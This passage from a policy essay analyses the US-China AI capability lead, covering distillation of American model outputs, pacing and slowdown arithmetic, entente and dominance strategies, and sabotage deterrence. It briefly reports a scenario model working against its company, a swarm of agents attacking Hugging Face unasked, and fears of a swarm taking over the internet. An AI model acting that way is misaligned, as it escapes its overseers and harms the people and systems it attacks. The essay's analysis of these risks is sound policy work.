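If the providers stopped every distiller tomorrow, Chinese laboratories would still have their other ways of following the leader, though most of these take longer or cost more than querying Claude. Perfect defences could produce a lead of roughly 9 to 13 months at most, the earlier estimate for a China without distillation, unless chip controls also tightened. A strategy that needs a one-year lead might therefore become feasible in time, but better defences alone wouldn't support one that needs several years.

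The lead could also be larger than it appears. Wildeford and Bearman compare the situation with the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in long-range missiles. Distillation makes Chinese laboratories look more capable on their own than they are, so cutting it off could reveal a wider gap, though it could just as easily show that Chinese engineers had needed little help.

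A rival that stole a model's weights would undo most of this work at once, because it would have the whole model, including its reasoning, and wouldn't need to send another query. Stealing weights becomes relatively more attractive as providers make outputs harder to copy, so a provider that spends heavily on defending its API also needs to protect its servers.

Defending against distillation could also backfire. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying on distillation could stifle original work. If they are right, making it impractical may push Chinese laboratories to do the research that would eventually let them pass the United States. This risk is real but distant, because most of those laboratories will be short of chips for several years.

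### Selling access while protecting it

Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's defences might cost it 5–7% of its revenue. Anthropic has said it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Distillers and resellers evidently brought in substantial revenue, and a company that blocks them has to be willing to lose that money even though it needs funds for its next model.

The restrictions also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of requests. If this means the share of legitimate requests, a business that sends a million requests a month could have up to 1,000 blocked and pay for some of them. Several developers also had to rewrite software that relied on handling reasoning traces in ways Anthropic no longer allows. But so few mistaken refusals can't explain a 5–7% loss of revenue. Most of the loss probably comes from distillers, resellers,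 or customers who left because of the restrictions.

The provider pays this cost alone, but everyone who relies on the American lead benefits, including the provider's competitors. If Anthropic blocks Moonshot and Google doesn't, Google gets Moonshot's business and the block does much less to protect the lead. A common standard for American providers and the cloud companies that resell their models would solve part of this problem, and Anthropic has called for cooperation among them. The standard wouldn't bind foreign providers, though, and it would give customers who dislike identity checks or surprise charges a reason to try a Chinese open-weight model, which they can run without anyone's permission. Protecting the capability lead too strictly could therefore reduce the American lead in deployment.

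A company can protect a new model's outputs completely by not selling the model, but then the model earns nothing. If the company does sell it, protection gets more expensive as it improves. Anthropic could start with the accounts that were easiest to recognise, and the distillers who remain will be the ones who look most like ordinary customers. If the defences really have cut distillation by 90% or more at a cost of 5–7% of revenue, they are cheap for what they achieve, but each further reduction will probably require turning away more legitimate customers.

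## Using a lead to buy time for alignment

A company with a lead can slow down as its models get close to a dangerous capability. It can delay the next improvement, move staff and chips to alignment work, and speed up again before its rivals overtake it. The basic reason to do this, according to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is that safety work takes time. Developers who have too little time at one stage can't make sure that the systems they build at the next stage will be safe. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so AI systems may end up doing most of this work, but they would need time too.

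### Proposals for spending a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted the United States to have a large enough lead to give up part of it for extra alignment work while AI systems were rapidly improving their successors. He thought a lead of a year or two would make that period much safer than a lead of a month or two. According to *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, Aschenbrenner sees alignment as a difficult but ordinary engineering problem, in which developers must prevent a limited set of failures. Extra months are most useful if he is right, because engineers can spend them finding and fixing those failures, whereas nobody knows how many months would be needed if alignment requires a scientific breakthrough.

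In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the leading American company slows down after finding evidence that its best model is working against it. A Chinese rival is only about two months behind. The company shuts the model down, goes back to an older one, and trains successors whose reasoning people can read. The US government gives it other American developers' compute, which makes up for some of the lost time. The strategy works in the story, but the outcome is invented, so the scenario illustrates the strategy without testing it.

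Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sorts plans by how much time they leave for safety work. His rough figures are:

- about ten years, if an international agreement mostly ends the race
- one to three years, if the US government makes extending the lead a top priority
- some months, if only the leading company is willing to spend its lead
- almost no time, if that company is unwilling and a few worried employees have to do what they can

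Greenblatt measures a company's lead against every less careful competitor, including American ones. A company that is seven months ahead of China but one month ahead of a careless American rival has only one month to spend.

### Amodei's plan and its limit

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now wants to slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 without anyone asking them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

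His September essay proposes three steps. Each leading company would let independent evaluators work inside it with employee-level access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that letting outsiders check a company isn't the same as slowing it down, and that every step that would slow it depends on someone else. Competitors would need an antitrust exemption to discuss a common pace.

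In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same), and pacing. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the evaluators but says companies haven't given them the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

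Under Amodei's plan, democracies can slow AI development by no more than the American lead, because he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead after that. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says those projects would then run the alignment risks that American companies had slowed down to avoid. If the Chinese projects survived those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points to a tension in asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead. The two aims are compatible if chip controls and better security slow China more than pacing slows the United States. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei thinks such measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. However, he expects the dangerous swarm much sooner.

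### If the follower slows as well

Amodei's limit also assumes that Chinese developers would keep their speed if American ones slowed. *America First*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, says this assumption is hard to reconcile with the claim, sometimes made by the same people, that China advances by copying American models. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models alone might slow everyone without a treaty. The post describes this as speculation and calls for measuring the share of each foreign release that derives from American models, which nobody has done yet. ChinaTalk is more confident, and expects that limits on American companies' compute or methods would erase a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it.

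How much of the lead survives depends on how copying helps the follower. Measure capability in months of normal American progress, and put the best American models at 0 today. The best Chinese models are then at −6.5, and by the IFP estimate they would be at −13 without copying. Now let every American company run at half speed for 12 months while Chinese companies' own work continues at full speed:

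1. The American models advance by six months, to 6.
2. Without copying, the Chinese models would advance by 12 months, from −13 to −1. That would leave them seven months behind.
3. Copying closes part of the seven-month gap.

Suppose the lead would be 7 months without copying. If copying always moves the Chinese models forward by 6.5 months, the lead falls to half a month. If copying instead closes half the gap, the lead falls to 3.5 months.

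If copying gives a fixed bonus, the result is the same as ignoring the link, because the Chinese models still move 12 months forward from −6.5. The link matters only if the benefit of copying shrinks as the gap does. In that case, Chinese companies make nine months of progress in 12 months, so the American slowdown cuts their speed by a quarter.

The cost depends on how much progress the leader forgoes, and a short stop can cost as much as a long, mild slowdown:

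- progress forgone = (1 − leader's speed as a share of normal) × months of slowdown

| Progress forgone | Example | Lead left if copying adds 6.5 months | Lead left if copying closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full speed | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 months | Half speed for 6 months | 3.5 | 5 |
| 6 months | Half speed for 12 months, or a full stop for 6 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 months | Half speed for 18 months | China ahead | 2 |
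| 12 months | Half speed for 24 months, or a full stop for 12 | China ahead | 0.5 |

A company that reaches a dangerous capability a year later than it would have at full speed gains a year but gives up 12 months of progress. Amodei's "extra year or two" therefore means giving up 12 to 24 months of progress. A lead of 6.5 months is too short for that if Chinese companies keep their speed. If copying instead closes half the gap, Western companies can delay by up to 13 months, the amount by which China would trail without copying. That is just enough for one extra year, but not two. If China would trail by only nine months without copying, the low end of the earlier range, even one extra year is too much.

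### Which assumption is closer

We would expect a fixed bonus if distillation always multiplied a follower's compute by the same factor. This can't stay true as the gap closes, because the teacher has less left to teach the student. After 12 months in the example, copying would have to recover 6.5 months of a seven-month gap, or more than 90% of it. Soon afterwards, the student would be overtaking its teacher mainly by imitating it. A stronger model's judgements can help a student improve beyond imitation, but there is little reason to think the bonus would stay at the full 6.5 months.

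The assumption that copying always closes half the gap has the opposite fault. It cuts the benefit of copying from 6.5 months to 3.5 during the slowdown, even though Chinese companies would keep their models and saved data. The assumption works only if some of their own research repeats what they had already learned by copying, and so adds less than 12 months of new capability. This is somewhat plausible, because a laboratory that copies solutions to hard problems skips much of the expensive search for them, and must start doing that search itself when it runs out of new solutions to copy.

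The fixed bonus is therefore probably more realistic in the first months of a slowdown, when Chinese companies would still be using material they have already collected. The shrinking benefit becomes more realistic as that material runs out. After 12 months at half speed, a remaining lead of two or three months seems a fair guess. The lead would be smaller if copying matters less than IFP thinks. If copying is worth only three months today, and its benefit shrinks in proportion to the gap, the lead falls to 2.4 months instead of 3.5.

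The example also works only if every leading American company slows down. A company that distills models can switch to whichever provider has the best one, so if Anthropic slowed alone, Chinese companies would copy OpenAI and Anthropic would lose ground to both. This is a practical reason for Amodei's second step, in addition to fairness to companies that go first.

Chip controls help a slowdown more directly. If they held Chinese companies' own work to three-quarters of its normal speed, the same 12 months would leave a lead of 3.5 months if the bonus is fixed and five months if it shrinks. Defences against distillation overlap with the slowdown, because both deprive Chinese companies of new American material. If providers had already stopped all copying, China would start further behind, but an American slowdown would deprive it of nothing more.

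### Limiting compute

A government could slow companies down by limiting the compute they use for development. ChinaTalk argues that this would shrink the lead less than people expect, because capability rises only with each doubling of compute. By IFP's figures, halving American compute would take 3.25 months off the 13-month lead that compute alone should produce. The actual lead would eventually fall from 6.5 months to 4.9 if copying halves the lead, or to 3.25 if copying takes a fixed number of months off it.

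A single cut in compute sets American companies back only once, because they return to normal speed as long as their compute then grows as fast as before. A company at half speed loses more of its lead every month. The cut therefore uses up less of the lead, but it gives only a few extra months for alignment work. Limiting the use of AI to automate research might slow companies for longer, but inspectors would find compliance harder to check than the number of chips.

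### Delaying release instead

American companies could also keep developing models at full speed but wait longer before selling each one. ChinaTalk thinks US regulation is heading this way but doesn't call this approach pacing, because capabilities continue to grow inside the companies.

Suppose they hold every model back for an extra six months. Chinese companies can then learn only from models that are six months older. Once this has taken full effect, the same calculation gives:

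| How copying helps | Lead of America's unreleased models over China's models | Lead of America's public models over China's models |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 6.5 months | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Closes half the gap to public models | 9.5 | 3.5 |

Delay therefore preserves the true lead and may widen it, as ChinaTalk also concludes. ChinaTalk's rough example is more favourable to America because Chinese companies lose a full six months of progress in it, which would leave the gap between public models unchanged.

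The value of the time gained also depends on where the danger arises. Six more months of testing before release are valuable if the danger is that criminals will misuse a model or that it will harm its users, but they help much less if the danger arises inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, belonged to OpenAI, not to a customer. A company that holds back its best model can also use it to build the next one, so a delay could hide the self-improvement that worries Amodei most.

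Outsiders also can't easily verify a secret lead. If the public Western and Chinese models were half a month apart, it would look to Congress and voters as if China had nearly caught up, and the companies would have to ask people to trust that they had something better in reserve. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training its own successor looks, from outside, exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Evaluators embedded in the companies could confirm both the lead and the safety work if they had enough access and the public believed them.

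A company that waits to sell its models must also pay for their development with revenue from older products. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies. This doubt is more convincing for a slowdown than for a long release delay, when customers could buy a Chinese model nearly as good as any American model on sale.

If companies ran at half speed for 12 months and also held models back for an extra six months, their unreleased models would end up five months ahead instead of 3.5, assuming that copying closes half the gap to the public models. But their public models would be only two months ahead.

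### Original research and faster progress

Chinese companies might respond to a slowdown by doing more original work. AI Under Heaven describes an industry that mostly waits to see what succeeds in America. A person familiar with DeepSeek's history told the writer that without ChatGPT the company would probably be working on self-driving cars. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, thinks Chinese breakthroughs have made models more efficient without developing the principles behind them, and wants the country to work on raising the "intelligence ceiling". If new American models stopped arriving, Chinese companies would gain less by waiting and have more reason to follow Tang's advice.

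But the change would take time, and a chip shortage would limit how many new ideas Chinese companies could test. AI Under Heaven says a slowdown "may be no bad thing" for the United States as long as Chinese companies feel pressure to copy and Beijing approves. ByteDance has barred its staff from distilling closed models since 2023, so a slowdown would probably affect it less than its rivals.

The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. The newspaper interprets Amodei's essay as a description of that situation. A laggard that advances mainly through its own research can speed up this way, but one that needs the leader's outputs would be trying to do so with less help than before.

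Chinese companies may not need to copy American models for long. ChinaTalk observes that AI research is mostly software work, and coding is the skill they seem to have copied most heavily, so their own models could speed up their research. In the 12-month example, suppose AI tools double the speed of Chinese companies' own work after six months. Their unaided models would reach 5 instead of −1, only a month behind the slowed American ones. With a fixed bonus from copying, China would be well ahead. Even with a shrinking bonus, the American lead would be half a month.

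Faster progress also changes what a month of lead is worth. If American companies have all doubled their speed, as METR found Anthropic roughly has, and Chinese companies haven't, slowing to half speed would return the American companies to their old pace and hold their capability lead steady. If both have doubled their speed, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead used to. Alignment researchers would then have more to deal with in the same time, except where AI systems can speed up safety work by as much. A two-month error in measuring the lead, which is well within the present uncertainty, would also have twice the effect.

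### Whether any lead will feel large enough

All these calculations assume that a big enough lead would persuade the United States to slow down, which Qian doubts. Chinese models have been months behind on Epoch's index for years, yet Americans have kept saying that China was catching up or about to win. She thinks the obstacle is psychological, because people afraid of losing a race look for evidence that they are losing, and they can always find some by looking at something other than frontier models.

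She calls these arguments the "but China" bundle. They include China's talent, electricity and data, which might help it build better models, and its strength in selling AI, spreading open-weight models and adopting the technology widely. For the resources that go into building models, she asks whether a Chinese advantage would change who leads at the frontier during a slowdown, and mostly answers "not much":

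- Talent. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- Electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it.
- Data. Both countries' developers pretrain on largely the same internet, where Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the content. Progress now depends more on post-training, whose share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expects to reach 55% by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. Raw data of the kind China has in abundance is of little use for that.

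If Qian is right, a larger lead won't settle the argument, and "get ahead first" will become a permanent reason not to regulate the speed of AI development. President Trump's position fits her description. Kumari reports that he opposes slowing down because America must not lose its lead, and people could raise the same objection to slowing down with a lead of any size. 80,000 Hours notes that David Sacks, who said every month of the lead counts, pushed as White House AI czar to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. He may have had other reasons, such as keeping foreign customers on American technology, but protecting each month of the lead was evidently not his only priority.

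Psychology explains only part of the reluctance to slow down. It is also reasonable to want a margin for error, because the lead is hard to measure, part of it may be secret, and a country that realizes too late that it has slowed down for too long can't get those months back. Some of the worries Qian sets aside also matter outside frontier research, since wide adoption of a weaker model could still strengthen China's economy or army during a slowdown.

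thezvi believes that the United States already has enough of an advantage to afford reasonable precautions, and puts the lead higher than Amodei does. The worked example supports this for short slowdowns. Forgoing three months of progress would leave America 3.5 to 5 months ahead, whichever way copying helps. For a full extra year, American officials would need to know that China would trail by clearly more than 12 months without American outputs, and that its companies would slow down when those outputs stopped improving. They could start to test the second condition with a short slowdown, by watching whether the next Chinese models arrived later or improved by less.

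## Coalition and dominance strategies when capabilities leak

A company that slows down development needs its lead only until it speeds up again. A coalition that uses its lead to bargain must keep it for as long as rivals need a reason to comply, and a country that seeks dominance must turn its lead into an advantage that rivals can never undo. Leakage through model outputs makes both bargaining and dominance harder, although a country seeking dominance could avoid much of the leakage by not selling its best models.

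### The entente strategy

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gave the entente strategy its best-known form in October 2024, and credited a forthcoming RAND paper with roughly the same idea. The plan runs as follows:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain and scales up AI quickly.
2. It blocks or delays its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
3. It uses the resulting advantage, "even just a temporary one", to gain military superiority.
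4. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy.
5. The remaining rivals become so isolated that they do better by taking the same offer and giving up the competition.

Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. He thought that, if all went well, the result could be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

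Scaling quickly keeps the coalition in front, but every better model it sells also gives rivals better material to train on. This makes denial only partly effective. If IFP is right that distillation is worth a fourfold increase in compute, laboratories with 16 times as many chips as their rivals effectively have only a fourfold advantage in building models.

Military capabilities leak less directly. Armed forces don't sell access to their targeting systems, so a rival can't query them, but the rival can build its own on a general model trained partly on American outputs. Anthropic says the Chinese army is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a military can field a new AI capability within weeks, as Anthropic expects, a six-month lead would give the coalition several months of use before the rival caught up. Weapons that need new factories would take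 longer, and the advantage might be gone by the time they were ready.

Leakage does the most damage to the offer of shared benefits. A country deciding whether to join would compare what the coalition provides with what it could get anyway:

- value of the offer = benefits with the coalition's help − benefits without it

Any country can already download a Chinese open-weight model that trails the American frontier by some months. Such a model may be good enough for a tax office, but the lag could matter a great deal to a bank defending itself against hackers. Sharing access to frontier models also makes the leak worse, because more customers in more countries give resellers more accounts to hide behind.

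But nobody can copy chips by querying a model. A country that downloads a free Chinese model still needs hardware to run it, and the coalition controls most of the supply. China can sell its own chips abroad, but Anthropic argues that China can spare them only if American chips serve its home market. Denying chips to China would therefore also limit Chinese competition with the chips the coalition offers other countries.

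The plan has a weakness because Taiwan makes almost all of these advanced chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. Such a war could destroy the chip supply that the coalition is using to attract partners.

It's also doubtful that China, the main rival, would ever accept. If it expects to stay six months behind indefinitely and to copy much of what it lacks, it may prefer that to giving up the competition. Offering more chips might not persuade it either, since Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200 when Washington allowed sales. The entente strategy therefore looks more promising for winning over third countries, mainly by offering chips and computing capacity, than for getting China to give up.

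### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic, which would sell many of the coalition's models, set a target for the strategy. In the scenario it hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 and their lead is growing. Chinese companies sell AI only to a few autocracies, and the United States has enough leverage to win China's cooperation on AI governance and trade. In the scenario it fears, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China adopts AI faster, and its army's hackers have spread further through American infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba data centres have become common abroad, especially in poorer countries, because they are cheap and good enough.

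Model capability is already roughly where the feared scenario puts it. To reach the other scenario, Anthropic wants the US government to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking tools, restrict Chinese access to American models, and promote American AI abroad. By December 2026, the new limits on renting chips and the providers' own defences had achieved part of this.

IFP estimates that each doubling of a compute advantage adds 3.25 months to a lead. At that rate, if distillation stopped completely, a 12-month lead would require roughly a 13-fold advantage, which the leading American laboratories already have. If distillation continued to be worth a fourfold increase in the followers' compute, the same lead would require a 52-fold advantage. A 24-month lead would require a 167-fold advantage without distillation and a 668-fold advantage with it.

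Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington strengthened its restrictions. Epoch AI puts the current national ratio at about seven. These figures come from different studies, but if the leading laboratories' 16-fold advantage grew in the same proportion, it would reach 25-fold. The lead would then settle at about 15 months without distillation, or just under nine months with as much distillation as before. The low end of Anthropic's target is therefore achievable if both chip controls and defences against distillation work. The high end would require a far larger compute advantage or some other source of acceleration.

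Chip controls may also have less left to contribute than this suggests. The AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and that sanctions made their compute about 60% more expensive. Together these estimates imply that American companies could buy 6.4 times as much compute, with the higher price accounting for a factor of only 1.6. The controls probably reduce Chinese spending too, since they limit how many chips companies can buy. The AI Futures Project still considers enforcement decisive. With weak enforcement, it expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, it expects a strong lead until 2035 or later.

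The date makes the target harder. A backward-looking lead can't grow by more than a month each month, so a lead of 6.5 months in December 2026 could reach at most 19.5 months by January 2028, even if Chinese progress stopped altogether. But Anthropic also describes its hopeful scenario as one in which China matches the American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. That is a forward-looking gap, which grows faster when the follower slows down:

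| Chinese speed from December 2026, relative to American | Backward-looking lead in January 2028 | Forward-looking lead in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Three-quarters | 9.8 months | 13 months |
| Half | 13 months | 26 months |

Counted forwards, Anthropic's target would therefore be roughly met if Chinese companies progressed at between half and three-quarters of American speed from now on. By its insiders' forecast, Moonshot would run at about half speed if it lost all its overseas compute and each release still brought the same improvement. For China as a whole to slow that much, companies that depend less on foreign data centres would have to slow down too.

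### How a short lead could become decisive

Some advocates want the United States to do more than bargain. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Aschenbrenner wrote that countries with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would have "complete dominance" over those without it.

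Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that for a leader to win decisively, superintelligence would have to bring a very rapid leap in military power and undermine nuclear deterrence. They think a leader is unlikely to win decisively by pulling away gradually, because rivals would see it coming and act, and because the gains would spread across borders. Leakage through model outputs is one way gains spread, so it makes a gradual victory less likely.

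A sudden leap could come from AI systems that do AI research without human help. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if all this made AI development only ten times as fast, they write, a decade of progress would take a year. A leader that starts first gains the following amount before its rival can start:

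- extra progress, in months at the old speed = lead in months × speed-up

A 6.5-month lead yields 65 months of ordinary progress with a tenfold speed-up, but 13 months with the twofold speed-up that METR estimates for Anthropic today. The argument that a short lead could be decisive therefore depends at least as much on the size of the speed-up as on the length of the lead. A tenfold speed-up is possible, but it is far greater than current evidence shows, and compute would limit it. In 2024 Amodei expected self-improvement to matter less than people imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, but he now worries about self-improvement much more.

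Better models must then become usable power:

- lead needed = time to design a weapon + time to build it + time to use it before the rival can respond

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a weapon that subdues rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence from one that gives a state complete control. An AI cyberweapon that suddenly disabled a country's infrastructure would be of the first kind, and since it is mostly software, a few months might be enough to prepare it. Complete control would require something like finding every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or shooting down nearly every missile. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States might win a war with China but isn't willing to lose a major city to do so. A plan to neutralise China's nuclear weapons would therefore have to work almost perfectly, and the sensors and interceptors it needs take time to build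 and test no matter how quickly an AI designs them.

### Keeping the decisive model secret

A country could gain dominance from an AI model without selling access to it. Once its systems began to improve themselves, a developer could keep the newest ones for its own research, so rivals would have no new outputs to distil. Past leakage would still matter because it would have reduced the developer's lead at the start of this final stage.

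The developer would probably need government money to replace the lost sales, and it would have to prevent espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on projects at most AI companies. They consider security against a superpower implausible, since it could take years of extreme effort. Most American AI companies would also have to do without many of their researchers, because more than a tenth are Chinese nationals and others would struggle to get clearance. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

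### Whether rivals would wait

Even if the project kept its secrets, China might attack first if it concluded that it was about to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already restrains both countries. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states that understand the threat don't try to gain a monopoly on advanced AI, because they expect rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would do so whether they feared that the state would control its AI or that it would lose control.

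The authors describe sabotage as a ladder of escalation:

1. Spies learn where and how the project works.
2. Insiders and hackers secretly damage training data, models or chips, so that training seems to fail for ordinary reasons.
3. Hackers openly attack cooling systems or power plants.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres.
5. The rival threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

Defending against all this would be very difficult. Above-ground data centres can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and underground ones take three to five times as long to build, can be sabotaged during construction, and don't remove spies already inside the project. Instead of fortifying data centres, the paper recommends that states make the threat more predictable by agreeing on what counts as escalation, building data centres away from cities, and letting others inspect them.

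Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to refuse to accept a large disadvantage in AI. This is a serious objection to dominance and a problem for Anthropic's larger target, since Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Both expectations could be right at different times, because a rival is most tempted to attack before the advantage is complete.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if a rival can steal from an American superintelligence project, it can keep pace and the project gains little, but if it can't, it may use force. A country that can learn from the outputs of American models likewise has less reason to bomb the data centres that run them. Better defences against distillation could therefore lengthen the American lead but also make sabotage more likely. The added risk of sabotage is probably small at today's gap, but it would grow with the lead.

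MAIM also has weaknesses. As precedents for preventive attack, *Superintelligence Strategy* cites Bertrand Russell's proposal for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. But neither attack took place, and both countries became nuclear powers. Those cases suggest that a state may well wait, even when it expects a rival to become much more dangerous.

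It is also hard to know when to attack. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR couldn't say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The target may also retaliate, and if it can rebuild the project, sabotage only delays it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists a commentary by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among differing views of the theory. Abecassis has tried to identify the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. In its present form, MAIM gives a good reason to doubt that rivals will wait, but a weaker reason to rely on them to act.

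### The charge that nobody wins the race

Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, answered Amodei the same month in *The Hopium Wars*, which calls the entente strategy a "suicide race". He argues that winning an ordinary arms race is better than losing it, but that if either side finished this one, it would be a disaster for both, because researchers are closer to building human-level AI than to controlling it. He expects an American race to make China race too, and both to neglect safety. If Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models, the effect on China is stronger than he describes, because faster American progress gives them better material to learn from as well as a reason to hurry.

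Tegmark would let countries develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes, as fast as they like. Developers of human-level AI would have to prove quantitatively that it is safe before releasing it, as makers of jet engines do. Regulators would also apply this rule to the development of systems that might be uncontrollable. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft.

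One commenter replied that the real disagreement is over which disaster is more likely, loss of control or a lasting AI-powered dictatorship. Someone who worries mostly about dictatorship can accept some risk of losing control to keep democracies ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues object that voluntary halts are impractical because militaries want hacking and other dangerous capabilities, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

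Katzke and Futerman reply that restraint can be rational even between rivals. They add a danger that Tegmark's argument doesn't need. Whoever controlled a superintelligence strong enough to defeat China could also overpower Congress and the courts, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect. Given all these dangers, they think each state would prefer mutual restraint and would build superintelligence only if it expected the other to. Their example gives both states 10 points if both hold back and 1 point each if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With probability p that the rival holds back:

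- expected value of holding back = 10p
- expected value of building = 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9 (about 11%), so imperfect verification would be enough. But this threshold depends heavily on valuing building alone at 2 points. At 9 points, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. At 10 or more, building would be at least as good as holding back whatever the rival did, and verification alone couldn't produce restraint. People who believe in Amodei's "eternal 1991" would presumably assign a high value to building alone.

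The argument applies less well to some coalition strategies than to dominance. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. A coalition could sell chips, widen its lead in ordinary AI and agree to limits on self-improving systems. Amodei's version is harder to separate from dominance because the coalition would seek military superiority and tell rivals to accept its terms or face "a superior foe".

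### Leads of 3, 12 and 24 months

The table assumes that each lead is what remains after leakage, that the United States keeps its compute advantage, and that the follower keeps its speed.

| Use of the lead | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for alignment work | A brief delay, with no margin for error | One extra year at most, again with no margin | One extra year, with another in reserve |
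| Head start for defenders | Urgent repairs to widely used software | Slower repairs to hospitals, factories and power grids | More time than most repairs need |
| Bargaining by a coalition | Chips and computing capacity, but little advantage in models | Models that partners would want, along with chips | A strong offer, but a frightened rival |
| Dominance, if AI doubles research speed | 6 months of extra progress, which is unlikely to be decisive | 2 years of extra progress, perhaps enough for a major cyber advantage | 4 years of extra progress, a large military advantage if rivals wait |
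| Dominance, if AI makes research ten times as fast | 2.5 years of extra progress, possibly decisive in cyberwarfare | 10 years of extra progress, possibly decisive more widely | 20 years of extra progress, probably decisive if rivals wait and the leader keeps control |

A 3-month lead is within the margin of error of today's measurements, so the leader couldn't be sure it was ahead. China might not attack, because it could reasonably hope to win the race, but Katzke and Futerman warn that such a close race leaves no time for safety. Dominance would then be a gamble on an enormous speed-up that nobody has yet observed.

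The coalition strategy best balances usefulness and risk when the lead is 12 months. Partners would give up a year of progress if they relied on Chinese models, while Beijing could still hope to narrow the gap by negotiating or by building its own chips. If the lead came mainly from compute, the coalition could offer to relax some controls in return for concessions. It would have less to trade if the lead came mainly from stopping distillation, because a company that reopens its models to copying can't take back what rivals have learned.

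A 24-month lead would be the most valuable and the hardest to hold peacefully. The leader would have time to slow down and negotiate, but it would also have the most to gain from trying to win outright, and China would have to guess which it intended. Inspections and a credible limit on self-improving systems could help China judge. Without them, China might treat a safety pause inside a secret American project as preparation for dominance.

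## Whether fast diffusion favours cooperation and defence over racing

A short lead wins little, and a long one may frighten a rival into sabotage. That suggests a strategy that doesn't depend on a lead. The argument for it runs:

1. Rivals obtain each new capability within months of the leader.
2. Winning the race is therefore worth less.
3. Countries then have less reason to race and more reason to agree on limits.
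4. Dangerous capabilities will spread in any case, so governments should pay for defences that work no matter who has them.

Chinese companies do match new American models within six or seven months, so the argument's premise is accurate, but its next steps are a problem. Although leakage makes winning the race less valuable, it also brings the competitors closer together, and close races can be the most dangerous.

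### A smaller prize and a closer race

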